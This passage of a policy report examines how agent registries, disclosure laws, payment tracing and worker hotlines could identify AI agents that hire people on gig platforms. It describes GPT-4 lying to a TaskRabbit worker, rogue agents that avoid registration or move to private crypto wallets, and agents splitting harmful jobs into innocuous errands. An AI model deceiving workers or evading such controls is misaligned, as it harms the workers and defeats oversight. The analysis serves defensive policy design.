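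An agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The provider is whoever operates or offers the agent, including someone who runs it only for their own use. The FTC could let providers register by self-attestation, which means vouching for themselves. The FTC or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft does not clearly require the agent to wait for the result, so an agent might work for six months before anyone examined its provider's claims.

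The user's authorisation, which links the agent to a person, has to be documented, limited in scope and revocable, and the FTC would write rules that let a platform verify it. CyberScoop reported that the list of providers would help people establish human ownership of agents, but the draft does not require the FTC to list each agent or each user. The user's account on the platform connects the agent to a person, so the link is only as reliable as the platform's check on that account. If the platform asked only for an email address, the list would identify the software provider but not the client.

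The draft also requires agents to keep real-time records of what they do, show them to the user on request, and delete them if the user orders it. This is a sensible privacy rule for someone who uses an agent to shop, but it would also let a client who had used one to arrange something illegal delete the agent's copy. Investigators would then have to rely on the platform's records.

The draft barely mentions workers. An agent must not harm its user, profit at the user's expense or ignore the user's directions, and it cannot pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's permission. An agent could meet all of these duties while hiring three people to watch a stranger's house at its user's direction. Platforms may shut out an agent that "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity", but this would help only after someone had noticed the activity.

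### Would the bill reach a hiring marketplace?

The June draft covers products and services with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Even if all of RentAHuman's roughly 787,000 profiles belonged to American customers, the site would have about 1.6% of the number required. Upwork and Fiverr, which have at most a few million active clients each, would also fall far short.

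The threshold might cover some general sites where employers advertise. LinkedIn has far more than 50 million American members, although the draft does not specify whether members who never log in count as customers. Facebook, where people also advertise odd jobs, would almost certainly qualify. The job site Indeed, where Luna found its staff, is harder to classify because many people search it without subscribing. The draft also covers only "consumer-facing" providers, so a marketplace that mainly serves businesses could argue that it is exempt whatever its size.

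Even an agent covered by the bill might be able to use large platforms without registering. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) says that only registered agents would be able to access these platforms. But the draft bill requires registration only for using the special interface, and it says that platforms "may" refuse agents whose providers have not registered. An agent that controls a person's browser and appears to the platform as that person would not need the interface, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address such agents.

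On some sites the bill could even make hiring by agents easier. LinkedIn removed nearly all the AI agents that Evan Ratliff had given their own profiles. It could presumably still remove them under the bill, because the right of access belongs to a user who authorises an agent, and "Kyle" was not a user. But if Ratliff had registered an agent to run his own account, the bill would have required LinkedIn to give it access on fair terms. LinkedIn would then know which accounts software was running, which may justify the requirement, but that is a different goal from keeping unknown employers out.

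Small marketplaces could still choose to ask for FTC registration. A law aimed at hiring would work better if it dropped the size threshold and covered any platform that lets software offer people paid work, since the newest and smallest sites are the most likely to accept agents.

### The state of the technical standards

Both schemes rely on standards that are still at an early stage. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* reviewed the draft in July and found that the technical prerequisites were not yet in place. The bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, 180 days to identify suitable open protocols or write model standards where none exist. These would cover how users grant an agent limited authority and withdraw it, how platforms verify the agent and its registration, and how agents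 keep auditable records.

NIST has started on part of this without the bill. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, to seek comments on a possible project. The paper focuses mainly on how an organisation can identify the agents on its own systems and control their access. This would help a company notice that its purchasing agent had started hiring people, but it would not help a gig platform deal with an agent of unknown origin.

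The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on a method called Web Bot Auth. A bot's operator publishes a public key, the bot signs each request to a website with the matching private key, and the website checks the signature against the public key. This shows which operator's software sent the request, but not which customer gave the instructions. A 2025 internet draft, *OAuth 2.0 Extension: On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents*, would address that gap by extending a common login standard so that the token an agent presents identifies both the agent and the user who approved it.

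Anyone can submit an internet draft, and it expires after six months unless somebody renews it, so none of this obliges a platform to do anything. Hadfield and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that industry could begin with existing and proposed standards, without a new law or government body. They seem right about the technology, since most of it resembles what websites already use for logins. Even with standards, someone would have to decide who runs the registry, how carefully it checks principals, and which platforms have to ask for an identity.

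### The agent that does not register

Rogue agents have no reason to register, and would either stay off a register or sign up through a front person. Hadfield and colleagues justify identifiers partly by the danger of two such kinds of agent: those that people hide behind, and those with no human principal, which might run on poorly monitored computers.

An unregistered agent can also easily claim to be human. On most platforms it doesn't even need to, because people assume a client is human unless something suggests otherwise. An agent can fill in a web form through a browser and write a job description that seems normal. If anyone asks, it can lie, as GPT-4 did to the TaskRabbit worker.

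A register of AI agents does little to expose the rogue ones as long as unmarked clients can hire freely. Imagine a platform with 10,000 clients, of which 3,300 are honest agents and ten are rogue agents posing as people. If all the honest agents register, the platform can set them aside, but the ten rogues remain among 6,700 unmarked clients. Their share has risen from one client in 1,000 to one in 670, which is an improvement, but no platform could investigate 670 clients to find one rogue agent.

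The register blocks unregistered agents only if the platform turns away unmarked clients. Every client would then have to prove that it is either a registered agent or a real person. This burden would fall mostly on people, who did nothing to cause it. Even on RentAHuman, a site built for agents, about two thirds of the postings came through the ordinary website. The proportion of human clients is presumably much higher on Upwork or a local noticeboard.

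### What ordinary clients would have to prove

The least demanding proof is a CAPTCHA, which takes a client a few seconds. It is nearly useless here because current models can solve many CAPTCHAs, and an agent with money can pay someone to solve the rest, as GPT-4 tried to do in 2023.

A document check with a live selfie is much stronger. It is also the know-your-employer check from the previous section, applied here to people hiring for small household jobs. Some clients would refuse to show a passport for a $40 job. Others have no valid document or no phone with a decent camera, and a few have good reasons to keep their identity private, such as a woman hiring help to leave a violent husband. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that identity systems can burden people who have to prove they are not AI agents, and they want registries to collect as little data as possible.

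With a personhood credential, a client would disclose less. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a government or another trusted body could issue each person one digital credential. The holder could then prove to a website that they are a real person without giving a name, and neither the website nor the issuer could trace where else they had used it. This would suit the woman leaving her husband. It would also limit an employer who wanted 50 accounts, because each credential would support only one account per site. But a platform that knew only that its client was a real person could not identify them after a crime. To do so, it would need an escrow arrangement like the one in the August design, and the client would have to trust whoever held the records.

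All of these checks also apply only at the time they are made. A person can prove that they are human on Monday and let software use the account from Tuesday. The platform could ask for fresh proof before each posting, but honest clients would find this tiresome, and someone helping an agent would supply it.

The line between a human client and an agent is also unclear. A shop owner might ask a chatbot to write a job advertisement and then post it herself, or she might let a browser assistant fill in the form while she watches. Most people would call the first posting hers but might disagree about the second.

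A platform could avoid this argument by asking every client which person or company is responsible for the job. A human client would give their own identity, and an agent would give an identifier that leads to its principal. In practice, this would be a know-your-employer check for every client, and the agent identifier would be one way to pass it. The identifier would still provide information that a passport can't: that software is doing the hiring, what that software may do and how to cancel its permission.

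### What identifiers can do without universal checks

Supporters of identifiers can fairly reply that the objection applies mainly to the rarest kind of employer. Every documented case of an AI agent hiring people has had a person or company behind it. If an agent like Luna started hiring people for something its owners had never intended, an identifier would let a platform reach those owners quickly, and they could switch the agent off. Hadfield and colleagues note that investigators eventually traced the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI, and warn that future attacks could be harder to attribute. An agent needs an account to hire someone, so the platform can ask for an identifier at that point, which isn't possible when an agent is breaking into a server.

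The reply is also stronger than the example of the 10,000 clients suggests, because platforms can observe how clients behave. The busiest agent account on RentAHuman typically posted every 28 seconds. That pace does not stand out now, because honest agents also post quickly. If all honest agents carried identifiers, an unmarked client posting that fast would stand out, and the platform could suspend it for failing to register without proving that it meant harm. The platform could also close its programmatic channels to unregistered agents, which would cost little and would not inconvenience human clients.

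A careful rogue agent could respond by posting slowly through a browser, as a person would. It could then no longer recruit hundreds of workers in an afternoon from one account. But this limit would not protect against an agent that needs only three workers, which is enough for the hypothetical surveillance job in the JURIST commentary.

### Duties to tell workers about AI

A worker might also learn that an employer is an AI because the law requires the employer to disclose it. The broadest such duty is in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The notice must come no later than the first interaction. The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act gave some existing systems more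 time to mark the content they generate but did not remove this duty.

Article 50 makes no exception for offers of work, so it should cover an agent that messages or interviews a candidate. If Mona, the agent that hired baristas for the Stockholm café, held its phone interviews today, Andon Labs would probably have to make sure it told candidates at the start that it was an AI. Disclosing this mainly when asked, as Luna did, would not be enough. It is less clear whether the article covers a job advertisement that an agent only writes and posts, since a person reading it is not obviously interacting with the agent. On a gig site, the advertisement may be all a worker sees before accepting the job.

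The duty also falls on the provider who designs the system, and the notice does not have to name the principal, so a worker could learn that the client is software without learning whom it acts for.

Other parts of the AI Act deal with hiring more directly. They class AI that recruits or selects workers as high-risk, and employers who use it to make decisions about people will have to tell those people they are doing so. The 2026 amendments postponed these rules to 2 December 2027. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already comes closer to employer verification. A business that collects personal data from an applicant must say who it is and how to contact it, and must disclose if it makes significant decisions entirely by automated means. A client who asks for a worker's name, photograph and location would normally fall under this rule, unless the job is a purely private or household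 matter. Few gig workers are likely to know they can insist on it.

American disclosure rules are patchier. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in recruitment or hiring, but this is employment law, which often excludes freelancers. California's 2018 bot law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to encourage a purchase or sale of goods or services. Gig workers sell a service, so the law might cover a deceptive offer of work, although legislators wrote it with customers and voters in mind. It applies to any public website or app, including small marketplaces, but protects only people in California.

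## Tracing payments back to the employer

A hidden employer can stay off every register of agents, but it still has to pay its workers. Tracing those payments is further along than the other defenses because most countries already require banks to verify their customers' identities. However, those rules target money laundering, which usually involves large sums, while gig pay is small and tends to arrive after the work is done.

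### A card payment through a platform

Suppose a client pays a platform $25 by card for a photograph of a shop window. The platform pays the worker in a separate transaction, and usually no bank sees both payments.

The client first pays the platform by card. The bank that issued the card had to identify the client when it opened the account. It records that its customer paid the platform $25, but not what the payment was for or who did the work. The platform's card processor has to identify the platform, which is its customer. It receives the client's card number and whatever name the client typed in, but not the identity documents in the bank's files.

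The platform typically pays the worker from an account that holds many clients' money. The worker's bank must identify the worker, but it records the platform as the payer, not the client. Only the platform's ledger links the $25 the client paid to the $25 the worker received, so an investigator who cannot obtain the ledger will have trouble tracing the payment back to the client.

International rules on payment information do little to fill the gap. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, revised its Recommendation 16 on payment transparency in June 2025. The revision kept an exemption for credit, debit and prepaid cards used to buy goods or services, and clarified what counts as such a purchase (FATF, 2025). A client who hires through a platform is buying a service, so the exemption probably applies. The police can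 still ask the bank who holds the card. According to a blog post by Cregis, a crypto payments vendor, banks have three business days to answer such requests under the revised rule, but FATF's announcement does not mention a deadline.

### A bank or remittance transfer

If the client pays the worker directly by bank transfer, the payment message can include the client's details. The client's bank adds them, any bank in the middle passes them on unchanged, and the worker's bank checks that they have arrived. Every bank in the chain can read them, the police can request them, and the worker will usually see at least a name on the statement.

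Remittance companies move money for people without bank accounts. The company identifies the sender in a shop or an app, and its agent at the other end checks the worker's identity and pays out. The formal record may stop before it reaches the worker if the last part of the payment is made in cash, by mobile money or through hawala, a system in which dealers pay out on each other's word and settle later.

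Under the 2025 revision, cross-border peer-to-peer payments of more than $1,000 or €1,000 must carry a name, address and date of birth. FATF also settled who is responsible for this information. The payment chain now starts with the financial institution that takes the customer's instruction, which matters when a payment app stands between the customer and a bank. Banks will also have to use tools against fraud and error, such as checking the recipient's account details. These protect the sender from paying the wrong person, but the worker learns nothing about the sender from them.

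Countries have until the end of 2030 to put the changes into effect. Mayer Brown's *FATF Revises AML Standards For Certain Funds Transfers* (2025) notes that each jurisdiction has to adopt them itself. FATF's changes normally take effect immediately, according to CGAP's *The FATF’s Revised Travel Rule*, so this wait is unusually long. FATF was still consulting on draft guidance in June 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF consults on guidance to increase payment transparency* (2026).

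Until then, older national rules apply. The EU's version, in force since December 2024, requires transfers leaving the EU to carry the payer's name, account number and a further detail such as an address. For transfers of up to €1,000, names and account numbers are enough, and the bank generally doesn't have to verify them unless it suspects a crime or the payer used cash. These exceptions don't apply if several transfers appear to be linked and together exceed €1,000. Repeated payments to one worker in the same week would presumably count as linked, but it is less clear that payments to 400 different workers would.

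The US version of the rule applies to transfers of $3,000 or more. In 2020, US regulators proposed lowering the threshold to $250 for international transfers, but they had not adopted the change by 2025. The photographer earned a tenth of even the proposed threshold.

Even when a payment is below the threshold, the client's bank still knows who its customer is and keeps a record of the transaction. The threshold only determines how much of that information is sent with the payment. For a small payment, an investigator may have to ask a bank in another country for details that the worker's own bank would have received with a larger one.

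### A stablecoin sent to a private wallet

RentAHuman initially paid workers through crypto wallets. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported that workers had to connect one before they could receive any pay, "with no traditional safeguards in place". If a wallet is private, which regulators call unhosted, only its user controls the keys, so no company holds the funds or a customer file.

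The client would typically buy stablecoins from an exchange. In a country that follows FATF's standards, the exchange must identify the client. It should also collect details of both sender and recipient when a customer moves tokens to a private wallet, according to FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026). The EU requires sender and recipient information for transfers of any amount through an exchange.

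The client then sends $25 in tokens from a private wallet to the worker's. No company handles the transfer, so nobody has a duty to identify either party or report suspicious activity. The blockchain, a public ledger, records the amount, the time and the two wallet addresses, but no names. To spend the money, the worker will probably trade the tokens for local currency, either at an exchange that checks identity or with an informal dealer who may not.

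Token payments are in some ways easier for an investigator to trace than bank payments. Investigators can follow tokens back from one address to the previous one without a court order, and if the trail reaches a regulated exchange, the authorities can request the customer's name. FATF lists obstacles to tracing, including long chains of private wallets and movement between blockchains. Transfers between two customers of the same exchange usually appear only in the exchange's own records.

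The trail may also lead to an exchange that never asked for the customer's name. FATF judged only 51 of 149 jurisdictions "largely compliant" with its crypto standards as of April 2026, according to CNA's *Organised crime groups move billions through crypto, global financial crime watchdog warns* (2026). In a FATF survey summarised in 21 Analytics' *2026 FATF Targeted Update Summarised* (2026), 58 of 66 jurisdictions rated transfers between private wallets as high-risk, but only 31 of 133 collected enough data to estimate how common they were. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026) says that no institution is responsible for identifying who controls a wallet.

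### Freezing stablecoins under the GENIUS Act

The company that issues a stablecoin can usually freeze tokens that other people hold. The issuer writes the program that controls the token, so it can add an address to a deny list without knowing who owns it. Tokens at that address then cannot move.

The issuer could instead keep an allow list, so that only wallets with identified owners can use the token. FATF describes a Swiss financial institution that plans to do this, with banks and exchanges verifying the owners of private wallets. Deny lists are more common, but an issuer normally blocks a wallet only after hearing from the police or seeing its address on a sanctions list. An allow list would let an investigator identify the owner of each wallet. FATF worries that people who value their privacy might stop using such stablecoins.

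The US regulates stablecoin issuers through the GENIUS Act of July 2025, which treats them as financial institutions. The Treasury's proposed regulations, FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), set out the Act's main duties. Issuers must keep records, report suspicious transactions, identify their account holders, and be able to block, freeze and reject illegal transactions. They must also be able to obey a "lawful order", such as one from a federal agency or court to seize, freeze or destroy tokens. Mondaq's *The GENIUS Act And Financial Crimes Compliance* explains that issuers must be able to freeze tokens even in private wallets and when the holder has no relationship with the issuer.

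The duty to identify people is much narrower. Many issuers deal directly with only a few large companies, mostly exchanges, which pass the tokens on to everyone else. Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* says customer checks would generally stop at these direct relationships. Sanneh's *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (2026) reports that US agencies provisionally rejected a "global" duty to check customers because they considered it unfeasible. The duty to report suspicious activity would also cover only transactions with the issuer itself, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). So an issuer could see one private wallet pay 400 others without having to find out who owned it or tell anyone. The issuer could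 freeze the wallet within minutes of receiving an order, but only after someone else had noticed the problem.

These rules are also not yet in force. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, finalised its own stablecoin rule in October 2026 but left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule (National Law Review, *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule*, 2026). On 19 November, *FDIC, Treasury Send Stablecoin Rules For White House OK* (Keely, 2026) reported that the Treasury had sent its anti-money-laundering standards to the White House for final approval. The proposal gives issuers 12 months after the final rule to comply, so they may not have to do so until late 2027 or 2028. The EU is further ahead because only authorised banks and electronic money institutions may issue tokens tied to a single currency there, and both already have anti-money-laundering duties.

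Some criminal groups have responded to freezes by issuing their own stablecoins. 21 Analytics describes a Cambodian financial conglomerate that launched a dollar token after another issuer froze more than $29 million linked to suspected crime. This is a serious problem for the police but probably a smaller one for employer verification, because a worker who needs to buy food wants a token that the local dealer will accept, and the dealer may not accept an obscure token from a criminal network.

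### What $10,000 of small jobs looks like

An employer that pays 400 workers $25 each, the median price on RentAHuman in February 2026, spends $10,000. Each payment is one fortieth of FATF's $1,000 threshold and less than a hundredth of the American threshold.

A gig employer's payments are small because the tasks are cheap, not because the employer has split up a larger sum. Launderers do split up large sums. FATF warned in 2026 about gamblers who make many small transactions to avoid detection, a practice called smurfing, according to Business Standard's *FATF issues alert on money laundering risks in gaming, gambling sectors*. In laundering, a series of small payments is suspicious because one large payment would have been more natural.

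How much a monitor can see depends on where it sits and whether it looks beyond a single payment.

| Monitor | Looking at one payment | Looking at the payer's whole pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Client's bank, card route | $25 to a platform | $10,000 to one platform |
| Client's bank, transfer route | $25 to a named person | $10,000 to 400 people, most of them new to this client |
| Platform | One task, worker and price | 400 tasks, with the instructions for each |
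| Worker's bank | $25 from the platform or client | Little more, unless many of the workers bank there |
| Stablecoin issuer | $25 between two addresses | One address paying 400 others, without names |

US banks must report suspicious transactions that add up to $5,000 or more, so $10,000 would qualify if the bank had a reason for suspicion. Sending identical small sums to hundreds of strangers within a few days is a poor reason on its own, because legitimate organizations do it too. A market research firm might pay 400 shoppers $25 each to photograph supermarket shelves, a robotics company might buy 400 videos of people folding laundry, and a university might pay 400 volunteers to take part in an experiment. A bank that flagged every customer with this payment pattern would mostly be questioning legitimate ones.

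A better test is whether the pattern of payments fits the customer. Banks already have to understand what an account is for, and the proposed US rules would require stablecoin issuers to do the same for their direct customers. A market research firm that pays 400 strangers is doing what it told its bank it would do, but if a retired teacher's two-week-old account makes the same payments, the bank should probably call her. The test would catch a careless front person, but not a shell company that had described itself as a market research firm from the start.

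To go further, a monitor needs the instructions given to workers, and the platform is the only company in the table that has them. A bank can see that 400 people received $25 each, but not that all 400 photographed entrances to power stations. Pattern monitoring is therefore mainly a job for the platform, or for a bank that can ask the platform questions.

Payment patterns can reveal mass recruitment, but a harmful job may need very few workers, and then even the platform would learn little from the payments. The three-worker surveillance job in the JURIST commentary, for example, would cost $75 at this price.

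### Tracing after harm and blocking beforehand

Tracing is much easier after a crime, because the investigator no longer has to pick one client out of thousands who look the same. If the police find a worker who photographed a power station, for example, they can start from her bank statement, which shows the platform that paid her. The platform's ledger shows which card the client used, and the bank that issued the card has a record of the cardholder. This takes two or three legal requests, perhaps some to other countries, and it works only if every company involved has kept its records.

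Where the trail ends depends on whose money the agent spent. If the agent used its principal's card for a job the principal never wanted, the trail leads to the principal, who can cancel the card. If the employer used a front person, it leads to that person. An agent with no principal might pay from a private wallet, and then the police would have to work out how the tokens got there. They might find an exchange account, or a victim whose tokens the agent stole.

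To prevent a task, a platform has to block the payment before the work is done. Platforms such as RentAHuman release the client's escrow deposit only after the task, so refusing the payout would only deprive the worker, who probably acted in good faith, of her pay. Refusing the client's deposit would be early enough, but at that stage the platform knows only the client's claimed identity and the content of the posting.

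Freezing an employer's card or wallet is most useful when one harmful task has come to light and the employer is still hiring, because it prevents the next hire. Authorities would need to be careful about which wallets they freeze. If a ledger shows one address paying 400 others, they could easily freeze all 401, including the wages of 400 workers who thought they had only been hired to take photographs.

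### Payments made by AI agents

Most of these rules identify the account holder, not whoever or whatever ordered the payment. This mostly helps with tracing, because if an AI agent pays by company card, the trail leads to the company, which is who an investigator wants to find. But an ordinary bank record wouldn't show that software had chosen the worker.

International bodies have begun to discuss AI agents, but mostly in connection with other problems. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, proposed that financial firms set boundaries on their agents and require human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain thresholds. Reuters' *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) notes that the proposals are not binding. They cover agents inside financial firms, and any threshold practical for a bank is likely to be far above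 $25. FATF's July 2026 update treats AI as a new risk factor, but 21 Analytics' summary of it describes agents as tools for attacking crypto systems and does not mention agents that pay people.

The gap is clearest in national payment law. UK rules assume that a person decides to pay, according to *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from RUSI, a British security think tank. It gives the example of a small business owner who lets an agent settle invoices below £1,000. A fraudster hides an instruction in an invoice, and the agent pays the wrong account. The bank can argue that the payment was authorised because the owner let the agent pay invoices, but she never consented to this one. The same dispute could arise over hiring if a firm's agent recruited people without being asked. The firm might say that it never approved their wages, and the bank's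 record would not show whether that was true.

New payment protocols for agents could help settle such arguments. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records the user's permission in digitally signed "mandates". If the user will not be present for the purchase, the mandate can set out what the agent may buy and how much it may spend. If a shop owner had signed a mandate for up to $500 of product photographs and the agent hired someone to watch a house, an investigator could see that the agent had gone beyond its mandate.

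Coinbase's x402 protocol, from the same year, records much less. A website replies to an agent's request with a price, and the agent's wallet signs a payment, usually in stablecoins. The blockchain then records the amount and the two addresses, but not the wallet owner's name or what the owner had asked for. Both protocols mainly serve agents that buy from businesses, so a hiring platform would have to adapt them before they could record who approved a wage. A signature also shows only that somebody with the right key gave permission. Identifying that person still depends on the bank or wallet company that issued the key.

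### Limits on agents' access to money

Hadfield and colleagues say that these protocols standardise how agents pay but do not stop a rogue agent from accumulating money. They propose a stronger measure, restricting agents' access to payment systems. Agents would have to pass compliance checks before they could transact, some kinds of transaction would be banned, and accounts linked to rogue agents could be frozen under agreed procedures. An agent that cannot accumulate money cannot hire many people, so the proposal would limit recruitment even if nobody monitored wages.

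They also give the main argument against overly strict limits, which is that they might push agents towards cryptocurrency. They consider cryptocurrency especially dangerous because it has no real barrier to entry, no identity layer, no way to reverse a transaction and little oversight. A rogue agent could then earn money in the informal economy and store it in hidden wallets, and investigators would lose the bank records that make tracing possible.

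This applies more to Bitcoin than to the large stablecoins, whose issuers can freeze a wallet. An employer that moves to crypto also needs workers who will accept it. When RentAHuman paid only in crypto, The News International cited reports that few of the site's users had connected a wallet, and the site has since added ordinary payment methods. A rogue agent without access to banks would therefore lose many potential workers in rich countries. It would lose fewer where people already hold stablecoins because their own currency is weak, a use that FATF mentions in its stablecoin report.

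Hadfield and colleagues suggest that AI developers could train agents to use only regulated currencies, or to refuse crypto unless a human explicitly asks for it. They think this may be a better starting point than extending know-your-customer checks across the economy, which would be onerous and hard to apply evenly. The training would cost little, and it should work on an ordinary agent whose owner has never thought about how it pays. It offers much less protection against a misaligned agent, whose training has by definition failed in some respect. Anyone running a model with freely downloadable weights could also train the refusal away.

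A limit on the size of each payment would do very little to restrict hiring. A bank or platform could instead cap how many new people an agent may pay in a day before its principal has to approve more. An honest market research firm could approve its 400 shoppers at once, so it would have no reason to move to crypto. An agent with permission only to restock a shop would have to stop and ask after its first few hires. But the cap would not affect an agent using a front person's account, because the bank would attribute the payments to that person.

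## Reporting lines for workers who suspect their employer

Unlike a bank, workers know what the client asked them to do, at least for their own part of the job. They could report suspicions through a phone number, a chatbot, a button on the task page, or a site where workers review clients.

A report stops a harmful job only if four steps succeed. The worker has to notice something odd about the task or the client, know where to report it, and believe that reporting is safe and worth her time. Then somebody has to pick her report out from the others and act on it, for example by questioning the client or suspending the account. Even if each step worked three times in four, fewer than a third of suspicious jobs would lead to any action.

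### What a worker could notice

Replies within seconds at four in the morning suggest that a client is software, as do follow-up messages every 30 minutes, which the journalist Reece Rogers encountered on RentAHuman. But an honest company's AI agent may behave the same way, and a rogue agent could slow down to avoid suspicion. A reporting line for suspected bots would mostly collect reports about law-abiding firms.

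Signs that the job itself is harmful would be more useful. The client might give a reason for the task that makes no sense, or tell the worker to lie to a receptionist. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *SBU launches new campaign against Russian recruitment of Ukrainians* (2026), Ukraine's security service asks the public to report offers of easy money and requests to drop off an unknown package, photograph a site, pass on information or buy certain materials at a hardware store. But much honest gig work also fits this description, such as the parcel collections and photographs that clients request on RentAHuman.

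If the employer splits the job well, as in the JURIST commentary's surveillance example, workers may see no sign of wrongdoing. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a legal paper on AI agents that hire people for crimes, Krook (2026) imagines an agent that plans a terrorist attack and hands out five legal errands: buy fertiliser, buy a backpack, rent storage space, find out where a major sporting event will take place, and buy tickets to it. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* gives the example of a freelancer who registers a shell company for a client and would pass a background check because the work is lawful.

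Human recruiters already assign jobs that look this mild. Security Outlines' *The Digital Frontline* describes 17-year-olds arrested by Dutch authorities in September 2025. Recruiters on the messaging app Telegram had told them to walk past embassies and two EU agencies in The Hague with a Wi-Fi sniffer, a device that detects nearby wireless networks. The teenagers might have found the task odd, but a passer-by would have seen only people walking.

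A worker is more likely to notice something wrong if the same client hires them repeatedly. Euromaidan Press' *From “easy money” to murder* (2026) reports a Ukrainian police warning that Russian handlers draw people in gradually. A recruit may therefore see the jobs getting worse and have several chances to report them. An AI agent could remove those chances by hiring a new person for each errand, which would be easy on a platform with hundreds of thousands of profiles.

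### Ukraine's chatbot for recruitment attempts

The closest thing to a large test of such a line is in Ukraine, where Russian intelligence services recruit people online for arson and bombings, often through what look like offers of casual work. In mid-December 2024, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) launched a Telegram chatbot called Burn the FSB-man, named after Russia's security service, the FSB. According to the SBU's *‘Burn the FSB-man’*, people can report which app the recruiter used, what the recruiter wanted them to attack, and the recruiter's phone number or nickname. The SBU chose Telegram because Russian recruiters use it most.

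An early SBU announcement, *SSU conducts information campaign ‘Burn the FSB-man’ to counteract recruitment of youth*, counted more than 1,300 reports. The total passed 5,000 by April 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* (2025), and 18,000 by February 2026, according to LB.ua's *The SBU chat-bot on recruitment attempts has already received over 18,000 reports* (2026). That is a fairly steady 1,200 or 1,300 a month. Ukraine's police also received more than 130 reports of attempts to recruit children, according to Ukrinform's *Police receive over 130 reports of Russian intel attempting to recruit minors*.

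To make sure people knew where to report, the SBU bought outdoor advertising, made television videos, worked with influencers, and sent officers into schools and universities with flyers listing their personal phone numbers. LB.ua describes a student in the Ternopil region whom a recruiter approached a few days after one of these visits. She told a juvenile police officer, and the SBU says her report prevented a crime and identified the handler. Her decision to go to an officer suggests that having a familiar person to report to may matter as much as having a chatbot.

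It is much less clear how many of the 18,000 reports were useful. The SBU said that the first 1,300 all concerned Russian attempts to recruit Ukrainians, but this may just mean that people used the chatbot for its intended purpose. The SBU did not say how many of those reports led to an arrest. Its other published figures mix the chatbot's results with those of ordinary police work. Ukrainian authorities detained more than 600 people over about 18 months to April 2025. In 2026 the SBU recorded more than 300 attempts at sabotage and terrorism, of which it and the police uncovered 249 and prevented 84, according to Interfax-Ukraine. They therefore prevented fewer than a third of the recorded attempts, and probably prevented some of those without a tip.

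Many of those detained did not report, and neither did two boys, aged 15 and 17, from the Ivano-Frankivsk region. Recruiters on Telegram had told them to build a bomb disguised as thermoses and carry it to a railway station. In March 2025 the handlers detonated it while the boys were still carrying it, killing the younger one and severely injuring the other.

Other recruits believed they were already helping the authorities. The SBU told LB.ua that Russian callers had taken elderly people's contact details from a pharmacy database, introduced themselves as SBU officers, and asked for help against a supposed traitor. When the real SBU detained one military pensioner, he still could not believe that he had not been working for his own country. Someone in his position sees no reason to call a hotline, because he thinks he is already working for the agency that runs it.

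Recruiters have also imitated reporting lines. In *SSU warns how to avoid fake pages of Burn the FSB-man chatbot*, the Security Service of Ukraine says that Russian services have set up clones of the chatbot under slightly altered addresses. An AI agent could do the same and answer every report with a reassuring message. A reporting button on the task page would be harder to fake than a separate address, but it would not help people hired through Telegram.

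### One-off saboteurs in the rest of Europe

Elsewhere in Europe, Euronews reports, Russia has used social media to recruit people, whom security officials call "low-level agents", to photograph military sites, start fires or spray graffiti for small sums. OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* cites a German security source who said the recruits often don't know whether they are working for organised crime or a secret service, because long chains of middlemen separate them from whoever gives the orders. A person hired by a rogue AI through a broker would have much the same trouble telling who they were working for.

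German security agencies have warned the public against becoming "disposable agents", but public counts of the reports that European campaigns produce are hard to find. More is known about who took the jobs. *Russia's low-level agents*, a study of 145 such recruits between 2022 and 2025, found that most were men in their mid-thirties, whom school visits like Ukraine's would miss. The head of a new Dutch police unit against espionage, quoted in Hvylya's *Why Russia's civilian recruits are far harder to catch than professional spies*, says recruits act for money, adventure, or reasons they may not fully understand themselves. Posters asking people to report suspicious offers are unlikely to work on those who find such offers exciting.

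### Trafficking hotlines and rating sites

Anti-trafficking hotlines take calls from workers already in a bad job and from people worried about a deceptive offer abroad. Charities run many of them, which helps callers who are afraid of the police, and a neighbour or customer can call on a worker's behalf. Their totals are hard to compare with Ukraine's because they typically count likely cases, judged from what callers say, rather than cases that a court or inspector confirmed. The totals also miss workers who don't think of themselves as victims, which would include most of a rogue AI's workers, since they would have been paid for an easy errand.

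Turkopticon, the review site for Mechanical Turk clients, has left much better records. In *Operating an Employer Reputation System*, the site's founders, Silberman and Irani (2016), counted 290,000 reviews of 42,000 clients between early 2009 and January 2016. About 35,000 people used a browser extension that displayed a client's ratings next to each task, so they could read a warning before accepting the work. In an average month, only about 1,000 workers posted reviews, equal to about 3% of the number of extension users. They posted 5,000 reviews in total. Most posted once, and a dozen or so posted more than 50 each.

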